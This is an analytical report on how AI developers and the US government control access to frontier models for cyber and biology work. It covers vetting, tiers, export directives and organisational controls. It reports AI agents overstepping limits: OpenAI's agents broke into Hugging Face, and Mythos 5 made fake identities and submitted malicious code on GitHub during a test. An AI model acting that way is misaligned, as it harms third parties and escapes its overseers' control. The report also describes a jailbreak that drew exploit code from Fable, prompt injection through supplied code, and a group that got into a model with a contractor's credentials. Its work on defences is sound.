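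Anthropic has moved more slowly here. Its *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a life-science programme it is setting up with the US government for Mythos-class models.

These programmes control access to chatbots and agents. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants tiered access to specialised biological AI models and to the data used to train them. Yassif argues that most of the data future biological models will need does not exist yet, so its producers could control access from the start, whereas removing published data from the internet would probably fail. Yassif leaves open how far the controls should reach, including whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or broader sets of biological data.

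### How much a tier changes

OpenAI measured the effect of its cybersecurity tiers with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It consists of requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits into one attack, bypassing a login check, or turning limited access to a computer into full control. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with its usual safeguards, completed 1.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

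This difference comes mainly from refusals. In one published example, Sol refused to write a macOS program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, while Cyber complied. The two models are much closer on tests of skill. Cyber did better on ExploitGym, in which a model turns known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on ExploitBench, a harder test of the same kind, under the standard limit of 300 turns. So Sol can build exploits, and the 1.5% reflects how rarely it does so when asked directly.

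OpenAI also trained Cyber further from Sol to improve it at certain tasks and make it refuse less. The jump from 1.5% to 95.0% therefore reflects changes in both access and the model. Daybreak Blue gives a better comparison for the effect of access, because its users get the same Sol model without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Under Blue, Sol completed 2.0%.

Removing the outer filter made almost no difference on this test because the refusals trained into Sol still stopped nearly everything. Getting past them took more training, and OpenAI needed more than one attempt. Its previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and researchers complained about the refusals. Blue may still be useful despite its 2.0% result, because the test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. The company gave no matching figure for the defensive work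 that Blue is supposed to support.

Anthropic's results show a much larger effect from access alone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how one model, Claude Opus 5.5, did on the 50 tasks of a benchmark called CyScenarioBench:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not in the programme | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | Not reported |
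| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The model is the same throughout, so the safeguards account for the difference. Defense Access allowed very little of this work, while Red Team Access allowed all of it. Opus still failed 16 tasks under Red Team Access because of limited ability or bad luck. Anthropic warns users in this tier that they may still meet some refusals, but the safeguards would not have slowed down a malicious user with a Red Team account on any of these tasks, so preventing misuse depends heavily on vetting who gets one.

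### What a verified identity proves

An ID check establishes who someone is, and a live selfie makes it harder to use another person's passport. Users become somewhat accountable, because the developer can ban a person and not just an account, and can give investigators a name. The check probably also deters people who don't want their name attached to what they plan to do.

Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what they will do. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned bug bounties could have a genuine passport. They might also look like a good candidate for Anthropic's Defense Access, since bug bounty hunters are one of the groups it is for. Many criminals would avoid giving their real name to a company that watches for misuse, but someone who is safe from arrest in their home country might not care.

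Professional credentials are better evidence of competence than of intent. A certification in offensive security shows that its holder can break into computers, which screens out people who are only pretending to be testers. But a skilled criminal can pass the same exam, and is more dangerous than an unskilled one. Some credentials may also become easier to obtain, since a firm could use an AI model to find a flaw, report it responsibly, receive a CVE credit and cite it in an application for Red Team Access.

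A client reference shows that somebody authorised a past test, but not that anyone has authorised testing the current target. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that they get permission for each test, but it approves an account rather than a list of systems. Vetting would make it harder for an impostor like the false Wikipedia engineer to get access, but it would do less to stop a real tester with Red Team Access from attacking Wikipedia without permission.

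OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that vetting works alongside other safeguards and that the company does not expect it to prevent all misuse.

Verifying that users are honest also does not stop their AI agents from acting in ways they did not intend. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from such unintended behaviour, called misalignment, as well as from misuse. In August, for example, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the company was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

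### Vetting 10,000 applicants

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 10,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. The developer's checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the other 9,950, so 5 malicious and 8,955 legitimate users pass. Vetting has reduced the malicious share from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,800 approved users.

The checks reject 995 legitimate applicants, who make up about 96% of everyone turned away. The share is this high, even though the checks are fairly accurate, because so few applicants are malicious. The checks probably reduce harm by less than 90%, since the 5 malicious applicants who get through are likely to be the best prepared.

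Repeat applications weaken the result further. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after a week, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. But if malicious applicants had a fresh 10% chance on each attempt, more than half would gain access within seven attempts. The real chance should fall with each attempt, as long as reviewers remember earlier applications and become suspicious when the story changes.

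The calculation so far assumes that only the approved person uses each account. If thieves take over one in 1,000 legitimate accounts each year, that adds about 9 malicious users, more than the 5 who passed the vetting. Many accounts also belong to organisations. If each account covers ten people on average, and one in 10,000 of those people misuses it, insiders add about 9 more.

| How the malicious user got access | Calculation | Number |
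| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the vetting | 10% of 50 | 5 |
| Stole a legitimate account | 0.1% of 8,955 | 9 |
| Worked for an approved organisation | 0.01% of 89,550 | 9 |
| Total | | 23 |

Suppose the developer tightens its vetting so that it rejects 95% of malicious applicants but also 20% of legitimate ones. The total falls from 23 to about 18, partly because there are fewer accounts to steal, but another 995 legitimate applicants lose access. Halving the rate of theft would reduce the total by about the same amount without turning away any more applicants.

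The theft and insider rates here are guesses, and a developer with well-protected accounts and careless vetting would face the opposite situation. Still, an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so thieves have reason to target it. This is a good reason to require security keys, as OpenAI does for individual members, although having a key is no evidence of the owner's character.

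### Who gets left out

The 10% error rate in the example is an average, and some legitimate applicants may be rejected more often than others. Suppose about 8,530 of them work for well-documented organisations and face a 5% chance of rejection, while the other 1,420 face a 40% chance. The overall rate would still be 10%. People who read the requirements and never applied wouldn't appear in the figures.

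Some biology researchers complain that they cannot apply for exemptions from OpenAI's filters. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan describes paying for a personal account because their university has no budget for an institutional one. The filters blocked a question about whether acidity changes inside cells during a virus's life cycle, and the virologist could not apply for an exemption without an institutional account. An immunology PhD student in the United States could not apply either, even though they had already given OpenAI an ID. Another user argues that the policy adds a barrier for scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to equipment and software.

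The forum users' central complaint is accurate, because OpenAI's application is for organisations. However, nobody has checked who these users are, and forums attract people with grievances. The rule also affects people in rich countries, as the American student's case shows, but it is likely to be hardest on researchers whose universities can't afford the right kind of account.

In cybersecurity, the complaint is more about competition. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the most advanced tools, and that they earn money from doing so. A firm with early access may find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match. OpenAI states that buying a contract does not guarantee access, but this doesn't help a small firm that lacks the documents or contacts needed to get it.

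Developers can reasonably defend starting with large organisations, because flaws in those organisations' software put the most people at risk and they are more likely to have the staff and security to handle a powerful model. Cybersecurity programmes have also become open to more applicants since Glasswing began. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a passport, a phone and a paid plan, and a small testing firm can get into the Red Team tier without being well known or accredited. The cost of the certifications will still be a greater burden for a five-person firm than for a bank.

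Developers can also share a model's output without giving people access to the model. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model, which someone who receives only a suggested patch cannot do. It therefore put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product and began working with security companies to build it into theirs. It also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defenders of critical infrastructure.

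Access through products works well for a hospital that wants its software repaired and has no interest in prompting a model. Its reach is limited, though, because only customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 when it became available in the scanning product. It also does little for a small security firm that competes with the companies building Mythos into their products, or for a researcher whose job is to ask new questions.

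Biologists without an institutional account need the model itself, and the obvious remedy is an individual route like the one in cybersecurity. The PhD student proposed a yearly check of a person's background, academic records and publications. This resembles Wybitul's idea of attaching credentials to individual users, and would have helped the student. It might help the virologist in Taiwan less. The student noted that background checks would be easy for US citizens and apologised to colleagues abroad. A fairer version would need to accept evidence from foreign universities and registries, and the developer would need someone who knows how to check it.

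## When governments decide who gets access

Developers alone decided who could use their most capable models until mid-2026, when the US government began to share in that decision. On 2 June it invited developers to submit models for review, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy that he worried could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security noted that the signed order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

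The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review and told them to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would select together. Under the order's wording, the public could wait longer than 30 days because the trusted partners would get the model first, though news reports often described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

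Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

The government could use export controls even on a developer that had not volunteered. These controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company shares the technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

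On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

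The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had earlier failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the company was Amazon and the model was Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

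On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Fable stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. One likely reason is that officials could approve a short list of Mythos users by name, which they could not do for a public product like Fable.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

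### From GPT-5.6 Sol to the trusted partner list

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group, roughly 20 customers according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved the customers one by one. OpenAI used milder language, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sol has since become available on ordinary paid ChatGPT plans.

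The government continued to help choose early users after these episodes. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The two accounts may partly reflect different ideas of approval, since officials could let a company set its release date and still object to names on its partner list.

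The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question had some basis, because in September Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

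By late 2026, the emergency restrictions on Fable, Mythos and Sol had ended. Security teams could apply to Anthropic for Mythos models through the tiers it opened in October, although Anthropic decided the most sensitive applications together with the government. The trusted partner list remained, but there were no published criteria for joining it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America.

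### Did the restrictions address a real risk?

The administration wanted to strengthen US cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI, according to the White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Anthropic's warnings about Mythos contributed to the alarm. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and basically said he had created "a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had worried people more than necessary but conceded there was "some truth to it", as AsiaOne reports.

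Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, argued that the action against Fable had no factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed any risks it identified. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

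This argument is about uplift, and Anthropic's tests support it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested, including its older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison.

The government could reply that the comparison covers only what the technique produced. Fable contains the same model as Mythos, so a bypass that unlocks a minor task might be an early sign that someone will unlock the rest. That worry is reasonable, but little public evidence supported it. Outside testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling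 every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Stamos therefore seems right about the reported technique, though that doesn't settle how safe Fable was overall. The government may also have had unpublished evidence.

OpenAI accepted the limits on Sol as a short-term step towards a wider release, but argued that government approval should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes the full statement, in which OpenAI also asks for "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI was objecting to improvised approval, so a predictable review might satisfy it.

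### What a government can add

A government has information that developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know which tools foreign hackers already have and which systems they are trying to enter, and a classified benchmark can use that knowledge without revealing it. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Coordination matters when several companies' models might find the same flaw in the same week.

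The clearest difference between governments and developers is legal authority. Anthropic could turn down a request to pause its release, but it had to obey the directive and did so the same day. The government can also prosecute someone who misuses AI, whereas a developer can only close their account. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

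A government could also hold every developer to one standard. Company frameworks differ in how they define dangerous abilities, and a firm that sets strict limits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the official benchmark as groundwork for a future mandatory system. But a voluntary standard applies only to the firms that agree to it. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to join a review that OpenAI, Google and others had accepted.

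The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

Finally, a government can help defenders that a developer might overlook. The order asks agencies to arrange access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would have been on the first Glasswing list, which favoured makers of very widely used software.

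### What can go wrong

A water company that wanted to become a trusted partner would find no criteria in the order, which also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The company might still sue under some other law, but without published criteria it would struggle to show that officials had misapplied them. Under Anthropic's programme, it would at least know which documents to send, and it could reapply if rejected.

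Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Before June, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. The Winnipeg Free Press reports that OpenAI's chief executive, meanwhile, spoke with Lutnick about Sol two days before its release. This does not prove favouritism. OpenAI faced restrictions too, and the report that prompted the directive came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers. But Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had grounds to complain of "No law. No process. No oversight" in these company-by-company decisions.

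Exclusion by nationality was particularly poorly suited to the stated problem. If Amazon's technique was dangerous, it was just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, whom the directive would not have affected. The directive shut out foreign defenders and some of Anthropic's own staff. It also burdened business customers, who might now need to check their employees' nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Withholding models from British testers has a further drawback, because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

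Delay harms defenders most when attackers already have similar tools. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks in June, and partners outside the United States waited longer. The voluntary review could delay each major release by up to 30 days. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues advise companies to treat this potential delay as a new risk of depending on frontier models. A month's delay may be worthwhile if the government uses the time to repair important systems, but defenders gain little directly if officials only test the model.

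### Three ways to decide

A third option is independent accreditation, in which an outside body checks applicants against published criteria. The table compares it with the two arrangements the United States has tried. The last row is partly a forecast, because nobody yet runs such a scheme for access to AI models.

| Who decides | Expertise | Accountability | Speed | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
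| The developer | Knows its model and can see requests, but has little secret intelligence | Can publish clear rules, but can also change them and profits from access | Days or weeks for most applications | Its own models |
| The government | Has threat intelligence, but knows less about each customer's daily work | Answers to Congress and the courts in principle; hard to check while criteria stay secret | Can stop a release in hours; slow at approving many customers | Every domestic developer if a law requires it, otherwise volunteers |
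| An independent accreditor | Can specialise in checking organisations, but does not see how they use the model | Published criteria let applicants contest a decision | Slow to set up; one certificate could then serve several developers | Any developer that accepts the certificate, possibly across borders |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding some of this independence to the existing order. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the models, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions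 they perform.

The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which removes one conflict of interest. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be less independent of the government than of the industry. According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and cost, but this would be manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

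Published criteria for partners seem the more urgent reform, since they would help applicants even if the government still made every decision. Accreditation could then take over much of the routine checking. The five-person testing firm from the earlier example now has to satisfy Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and a shared certificate could save it one of those applications. Both developers would still need to monitor how the firm used its account.

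Approving customers one at a time makes poor use of the government's advantages. Officials don't need to review each customer to use threat intelligence or stop a dangerous release. The government handled about 20 customers for Sol, a tiny fraction of the defenders who could use such a model. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Congress would have to pass that law.

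## Controls inside the organisation that uses the model

A developer or government that approves a customer organisation knows little about the employees who will use the model. A bank could describe its security team accurately in its application and then also give access to an intern, or to a tester who shares a login with friends.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Because the contractor already had access,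 the group didn't have to deceive anyone vetting applicants.

Other intruders want money or free computing. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Criminals also use forums to sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026).

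A customer organisation needs different controls to guard against stolen accounts, curious employees, leaked keys, and agents that access systems they should not.

### Switching access on

In most of Anthropic's products, approval changes nothing until an administrator assigns the access to particular people. In Claude Console, where companies manage programs that call Claude, Anthropic sets out these steps:

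1. Create a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members and settings, or choose an existing one. The default workspace is not eligible.
2. Add only the people who should have the access.
3. Open the Programs page, select the approved tier and switch it on for that workspace.
4. Fix any setting that the Console marks as falling short of the tier's requirements. The workspace stays inactive until it meets them.

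On Claude Enterprise, the administrator instead creates a custom role, assigns the chosen groups of staff to it and adds the tier. The built-in roles never include this access. Either way, employees outside the chosen groups remain under the default safeguards. The Team plan cannot limit access to particular groups, so everyone on it gets Defense Access.

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. Every administrator in the Console counts as a user, and if a company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit. A company with Red Team Access, 74 testers and one administrator would cut off its whole team by appointing a second administrator. This is a harsh penalty for a clerical error, but it gives companies a good reason to remove people who have changed jobs. In the two upper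 tiers, a company may add only members of the team it named in its application.

### Logins, keys and devices

An ordinary one-time code does not fully protect an account, because a criminal can build a fake login page, collect the victim's password and code, and enter both on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as physical security keys, tie the login to the real site's address, so nothing collected by a fake page can be used to log in. Anthropic requires such methods for its two upper tiers and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

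Sugue reports that criminals also take over sessions after the user has logged in, which a secure login does not prevent. They can do this through malware on a home computer, for example. Red Team Access therefore requires company accounts and devices that the organisation controls. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which lets a company run all its logins through one system and end a departing employee's access there.

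API keys are riskier than passwords in one respect, because a program can use a key with no further login. A programmer might leave one in code that they later publish. Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage, but if a key leaks at a random point in its week, the thief still has three and a half days with it on average. That is long enough for a very large bill or a serious attack. Anthropic is therefore phasing keys out of the programme. The Console already requires customers to turn them off for the two upper tiers, and Defense Access will stop allowing them on 15 December. (Anthropic still asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace their keys weekly, perhaps because some customers connect by other routes.)

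Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement, in which a program first gets a signed token from an identity system that the customer already runs, for example through Amazon or GitHub. The program sends this token to Anthropic, which checks it against rules that the customer's administrator has set and returns a second token. The second token works only for a designated software account and expires soon, so somebody who finds it in published code will probably be too late to use it.

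The switch can fail without anyone noticing. Aembit, a security vendor, highlights a warning in Anthropic's documentation that a program will silently use an old key instead if one remains in its settings. The administrator therefore has to find and delete the old keys as well as set up the new system.

### What an agent can reach

These controls do not stop an authorised user's agent from going to the wrong place. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software, during a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The evaluators had legitimate access, so better logins would not have prevented this.

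Limits on outbound network traffic address this problem. A company can route all connections from the agent's machine through a filter that allows only listed destinations. An agent that misreads an address, or tries to attack a supplier's server, then can't connect. But the list has to be narrow. Many programming tasks need code from GitHub, and a filter that allowed all traffic to GitHub would not have stopped Mythos from submitting code there. To prevent that, the company would also have to block uploads or give the agent a local copy of the code.

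Anthropic requires outbound controls for its two upper tiers. OpenAI recommends isolated environments and a defined scope of authorisation, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*.

### Approval by habit

Individual users can also limit what their agents do. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who tire of the prompts can put the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or turn off the permission checks.

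Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

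Some users also turn off permission checks instead of reviewing each action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks already bypassed.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. Even so, the gap between the classifier and the testers is large enough that prompting for every command looks like a poor safeguard.

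Asking users for approval less often may work better. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that people think about questions that are worth asking. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code's auto mode may suit penetration testers less well than other programmers because testers' normal work includes many actions that look destructive or target somebody else's system. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, and the tester is likely to start approving them by habit again. A network filter is more dependable because it works the same way even when the tester is tired.

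Administrators can set the default mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. They can also add "hard deny" rules for actions the classifier should never approve, even at a user's request. For a testing team, these actions could include sending code or passwords to an outside address.

### Work for clients

The five-person testing firm from the earlier example needs Anthropic's approval for each service it sells. The rules depend mainly on whether clients can direct the model.

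- In a *managed service*, the firm's own staff run Claude, and the client sees only reviewed work, such as a report or repaired code.
- In a *constrained product*, the client uses a tool built on Claude, such as a scanner that returns suggested patches. The client can start a scan but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output.
- In an *unconstrained product*, the client can instruct the model, for instance through a chat box, or see its responses as written.

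Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and constrained products, but constrained products must be for defensive work and have data retention turned on. It does not yet approve unconstrained products, which would give unvetted customers direct use of the model's restricted abilities. An applicant for a managed service must name a company officer who signs off and, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, confirm six security commitments.

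Even with a managed service, clients have one indirect way to steer the model. They could hide instructions in the code they supply, a technique called prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But those attacks aimed at harms like data theft and fraud, so the test is weaker evidence about a client who wants to extract an exploit.

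A company that serves customers with Claude can still use the programme internally. In the Console, it keeps customer traffic in a separate workspace that doesn't have the extra access. On a Team plan it can't make this separation, so it must not serve customers from that account without approval.

### How OpenAI's rules compare

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, access also stays off after approval until an owner turns it on. A workspace owner enables Daybreak for particular roles in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. For API access, an organisation owner has to enable each project separately, so a team leader who owns only a project can't give their own team access. The guide sets no fixed number of users, but only approved users may have access. Before the first piece of work, the organisation should name one person to run it and another to review it.

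In OpenAI's Codex app, users who sign in through ChatGPT get the standard safeguards until they turn Daybreak on. A tester can therefore leave it off for ordinary programming, although people who turn it on every morning may soon do so without thinking.

Organisations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. API access to GPT-6 Cyber normally also requires an allowlist of internet addresses. The allowlist would block someone using a stolen key from an unlisted address, but it does not control which systems the agent contacts once it is running on an approved machine.

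OpenAI distinguishes more sharply between a company's own security work and work for clients. Ordinary Daybreak access excludes security services sold to others, so a testing firm that uses it for a client breaks OpenAI's rules even with the client's written permission. Such firms have to apply to a partner programme, which offers two routes similar to Anthropic's: products with "curated outputs", and managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model.

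### What the developer can check

A developer can *enforce* a control when its own systems do not work without it. For other controls, the developer asks the customer to *attest*, or formally state, that the control is in place. The table shows how this works for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

| Control | Failure it mainly prevents | Enforced or attested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment by role or workspace | A curious employee tries the model | Enforced, but the customer chooses the people |
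| Limit of 75 users | Access spreads through the company | Enforced |
| Phishing-resistant login | A thief takes over an account | Attested |
| Company accounts and devices | A thief takes over an account or session | Attested |
| API keys turned off | A key leaks | Enforced in Claude Console |
| Outbound network limits | An agent reaches the wrong system | Attested |
| Background checks | A dishonest employee gets access | Attested |
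| No unapproved client work | An outsider steers the model | Mostly contractual; a breach can end access |

Anthropic can enforce rules about accounts and keys because these are part of its own service, but it can't see a customer's laptops or network filter settings. A customer could attest honestly to its controls in October, then loosen the filter in November because it kept interrupting work, and Anthropic might find out only after an incident.

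A developer can check some of these controls technically, as OpenAI does. When an individual applicant registers a security key, OpenAI requires signed information from the key identifying its hardware model, and rejects passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. Users who later turn off the required account security can lose their Daybreak access. This check does not apply to organisations, which follow their own onboarding rules. Network limits are harder to verify from outside the organisation, although they are among the few controls that can stop an agent from attacking the wrong target.

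### A 400-person company

Suppose that a company with 400 employees makes payroll software, and that 12 of them test its security by attacking it. The company uses Claude Console, and Anthropic has approved it for both Red Team and Defense Access. The administrator might divide up the access like this:

| Group | People | Access | What their agents may reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing team | 12 | Red Team | A copy of the product on an isolated network, with invented salary records |
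| Security operations | 8 | Defense | Copies of system logs, and a sealed machine for studying malware |
| Developers who handle reported flaws | 30 | Defense | Their own code and a test server, but not the live payroll database |
| Everyone else | 350 | None | Whatever their normal work requires, under the default safeguards |

The two tiers go in separate workspaces. Each agent needs a connection to Claude, so even the sealed machine has one permitted destination. If the testers have to attack the live product, the administrator opens the filter only to the addresses in the written authorisation and closes it when the test ends. The company's customer-support chatbot stays in another workspace with no extra access.

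With three administrators, the company uses 15 of its 75 places in the Red Team tier. The other 60 cannot go to the 30 developers, because the developers are not on the team that the company named. The company also cannot simply add an outside tester it hires for a month, because Anthropic expects the tester's own firm to apply.

An accountant who asks Claude for a working exploit out of curiosity now gets a refusal. If a tester falls for a fake login page, their security key won't work there. If a developer publishes code containing an access token, the token soon expires. If a tester's agent finds the address of the bank that pays the salaries and tries to break in, the filter blocks the connection, even if the tester approved the command without reading it.

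One of the company's own testers could still build an exploit on the isolated network, where every step is permitted, and take it home to use against customers who run the same software. Background checks make this less likely, but someone has to review the testers' work to catch it.

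## Human review of high-stakes uses

The payroll tester who takes an exploit home has not broken through any technical control, so to catch the theft, someone has to look at what the tester did, understand it and be able to object. Security testing, biology and military targeting all have people whose job is to do this before, or sometimes after, a consequential act. Most of these reviewers' procedures are older than the AI models that now supply some of the material they review.

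### Permission to attack a system

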